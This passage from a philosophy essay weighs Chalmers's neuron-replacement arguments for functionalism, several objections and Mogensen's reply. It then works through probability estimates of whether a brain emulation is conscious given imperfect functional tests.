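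3. Take one of those two brains and install, as a backup, the circuit that distinguishes it from the other. Add a switch between the original circuit and the backup.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the person's experience jump between the two colours.
5. The organisation is the same in both positions, so she notices nothing, even if she is paying full attention.
6. That is extremely implausible, so Robot sees red.

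Chalmers notes that the switch can't join circuits that run at very different speeds, so the argument doesn't rule out that speed alone changes experience. He also notes that it doesn't rule out that experience depends directly on a system's past. This second possibility is somewhat relevant to a copy that began in a scanner and never had the woman's childhood. Chalmers finds both possibilities arbitrary, because the past normally affects experience only through the physical traces it leaves.

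He also says that someone could in principle try the switch and report what happened, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. This overstates the report's value, since he notes that we know in advance the subject will report no change. The argument has to rest on how implausible it is that a change would go unnoticed.

### Objections to gradual replacement

Some critics doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers replies that, if they are right, no silicon system has the same organisation as a brain, so his principle doesn't apply to silicon.

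Searle imagines a more disturbing outcome for the patient. As her sight disappears, she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice calmly saying that she sees a red object. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in the system for these new thoughts to occur. The remaining neurons do what they always did, the chips do what the missing neurons did, and neither process corresponds to horror. This reply seems decisive against anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what a brain does.

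Other objections concern Joe's mistakes. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers says that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Ned Block, a philosopher who favours a biological view, objects that Joe is impaired too, since he can no longer observe his own experience. Calling him healthy because his functional organisation is intact would assume the point at issue. Mogensen thinks this objection exposes a real weakness, though he wouldn't be surprised if Chalmers's side could repair it.

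Anyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already accepts that the functional organisation it shares with Joe can produce sincere-sounding false reports, so they may have no reason to trust Joe's reports either. Chalmers relies on the rule that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experiences, but all the evidence for that rule comes from people whose brains contain only neurons.

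Sebastián and Martínez, whose 2024 paper Mogensen discusses, attack the claim that experience couldn't vanish suddenly. They imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = L·H + H³ − H⁵

where L falls as the number of working neurons falls. H settles where the right-hand side is zero. For L = 0 this happens at H = 1, and for L = −0.25 at about 0.71. Just below −0.25 the equation has no solution except H = 0, so one more lost neuron would make vividness collapse. Mogensen finds no positive reason to believe that experience follows such an equation. The example doesn't fully avoid the problem of Joe either, because vividness has already dropped by 29 percent before the collapse, and he hasn't noticed.

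Mogensen's own reply avoids both sudden loss and fading. He compares the patient to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of somebody else or a fainter Aristotle. Suppose that an experience is similarly a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Joe then never has a faint pink experience to be wrong about. It is indeterminate whether he has his original, vivid experience, and he certainly has no other.

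This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that consciousness can be a borderline matter. Chalmers and many others find this hard to make sense of, although it is also hard to believe that evolution produced the first conscious animal in one sharp step. The second is that parts of a conscious brain have no experience on their own. Otherwise engineers could replace only Joe's visual neurons, and he would still experience sounds and smells but have no visual experience, while insisting that he could see. Mogensen argues that both assumptions are plausible but doesn't claim to have proved either.

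The argument is still strong against someone who thinks that experience would dim as neurons disappeared, because that person has to accept that a case like Joe's is possible. It is much weaker against Mogensen's kind of biological view. Chalmers calls it a plausibility argument, and it should probably make us more confident in functionalism, but not certain.

### How much a better test can achieve

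Suppose that, after weighing all this, someone is 60 percent confident that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a copy has no chance of being conscious if organisation isn't enough, or if the copy lacks the right organisation. Then

P(copy is conscious) = 0.6 × P(copy has the right organisation)

If confidence in functionalism is 0.6 and tests make a functional match 90 percent probable, the probability that the copy is conscious is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Tests that make a match 99 percent probable raise this to 0.594. Even a perfect functional test would raise it only to 0.6. An argument that increased confidence in functionalism from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise it to 0.63, even with the weaker tests.

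The 60 percent figure is only an illustration, as is the assumption that the copy has no chance of being conscious under any rival view. That assumption is too pessimistic for copy C. Suppose someone assigns half of the remaining 40 percent to IIT and thinks hardware like C's has an 80 percent chance of being conscious if IIT is true. With the weaker tests, C's probability of being conscious is then 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.70, while A's stays at 0.54 if A can't be conscious under IIT. For this person, changing the hardware would raise the probability more than perfecting the tests would.

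### Proxies that share an assumption

Bayne and colleagues recommend comparing several tests, because different tests are less likely to go wrong in the same way. But most of the proxies available for an emulation could share the same error. Matching activity, matching behaviour, self-reports and a wake-like perturbational complexity index (PCI) are all evidence that the emulation functions like the original person, but they are evidence of experience only if functioning like that person is enough for experience.

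Suppose a copy has a 50 percent chance of being a functional match before any testing. Suppose also that 90 percent of matching copies and 10 percent of the others pass each proxy, independently of their results on the other proxies. Each pass then multiplies the odds of a match by nine.

| Proxies passed | Probability of a functional match | Probability that the copy is conscious |
|---|---|---|
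| 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.599 |

The second and third passes make a functional match almost certain but hardly change the last column. In practice they would add even less, because the proxies aren't independent. A copy whose neurons behave correctly will usually talk correctly too. Similarly, three thermometers calibrated against the same faulty thermometer will agree with each other, but this is no evidence that they are accurate.

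Agreement between proxies would be stronger evidence if they relied on different assumptions. If C matched the woman functionally and researchers could also establish that its hardware had a high physical Φ, the high Φ would be evidence that C was conscious even if functionalism were false. IIT's supporters expect the two proxies to disagree about A.
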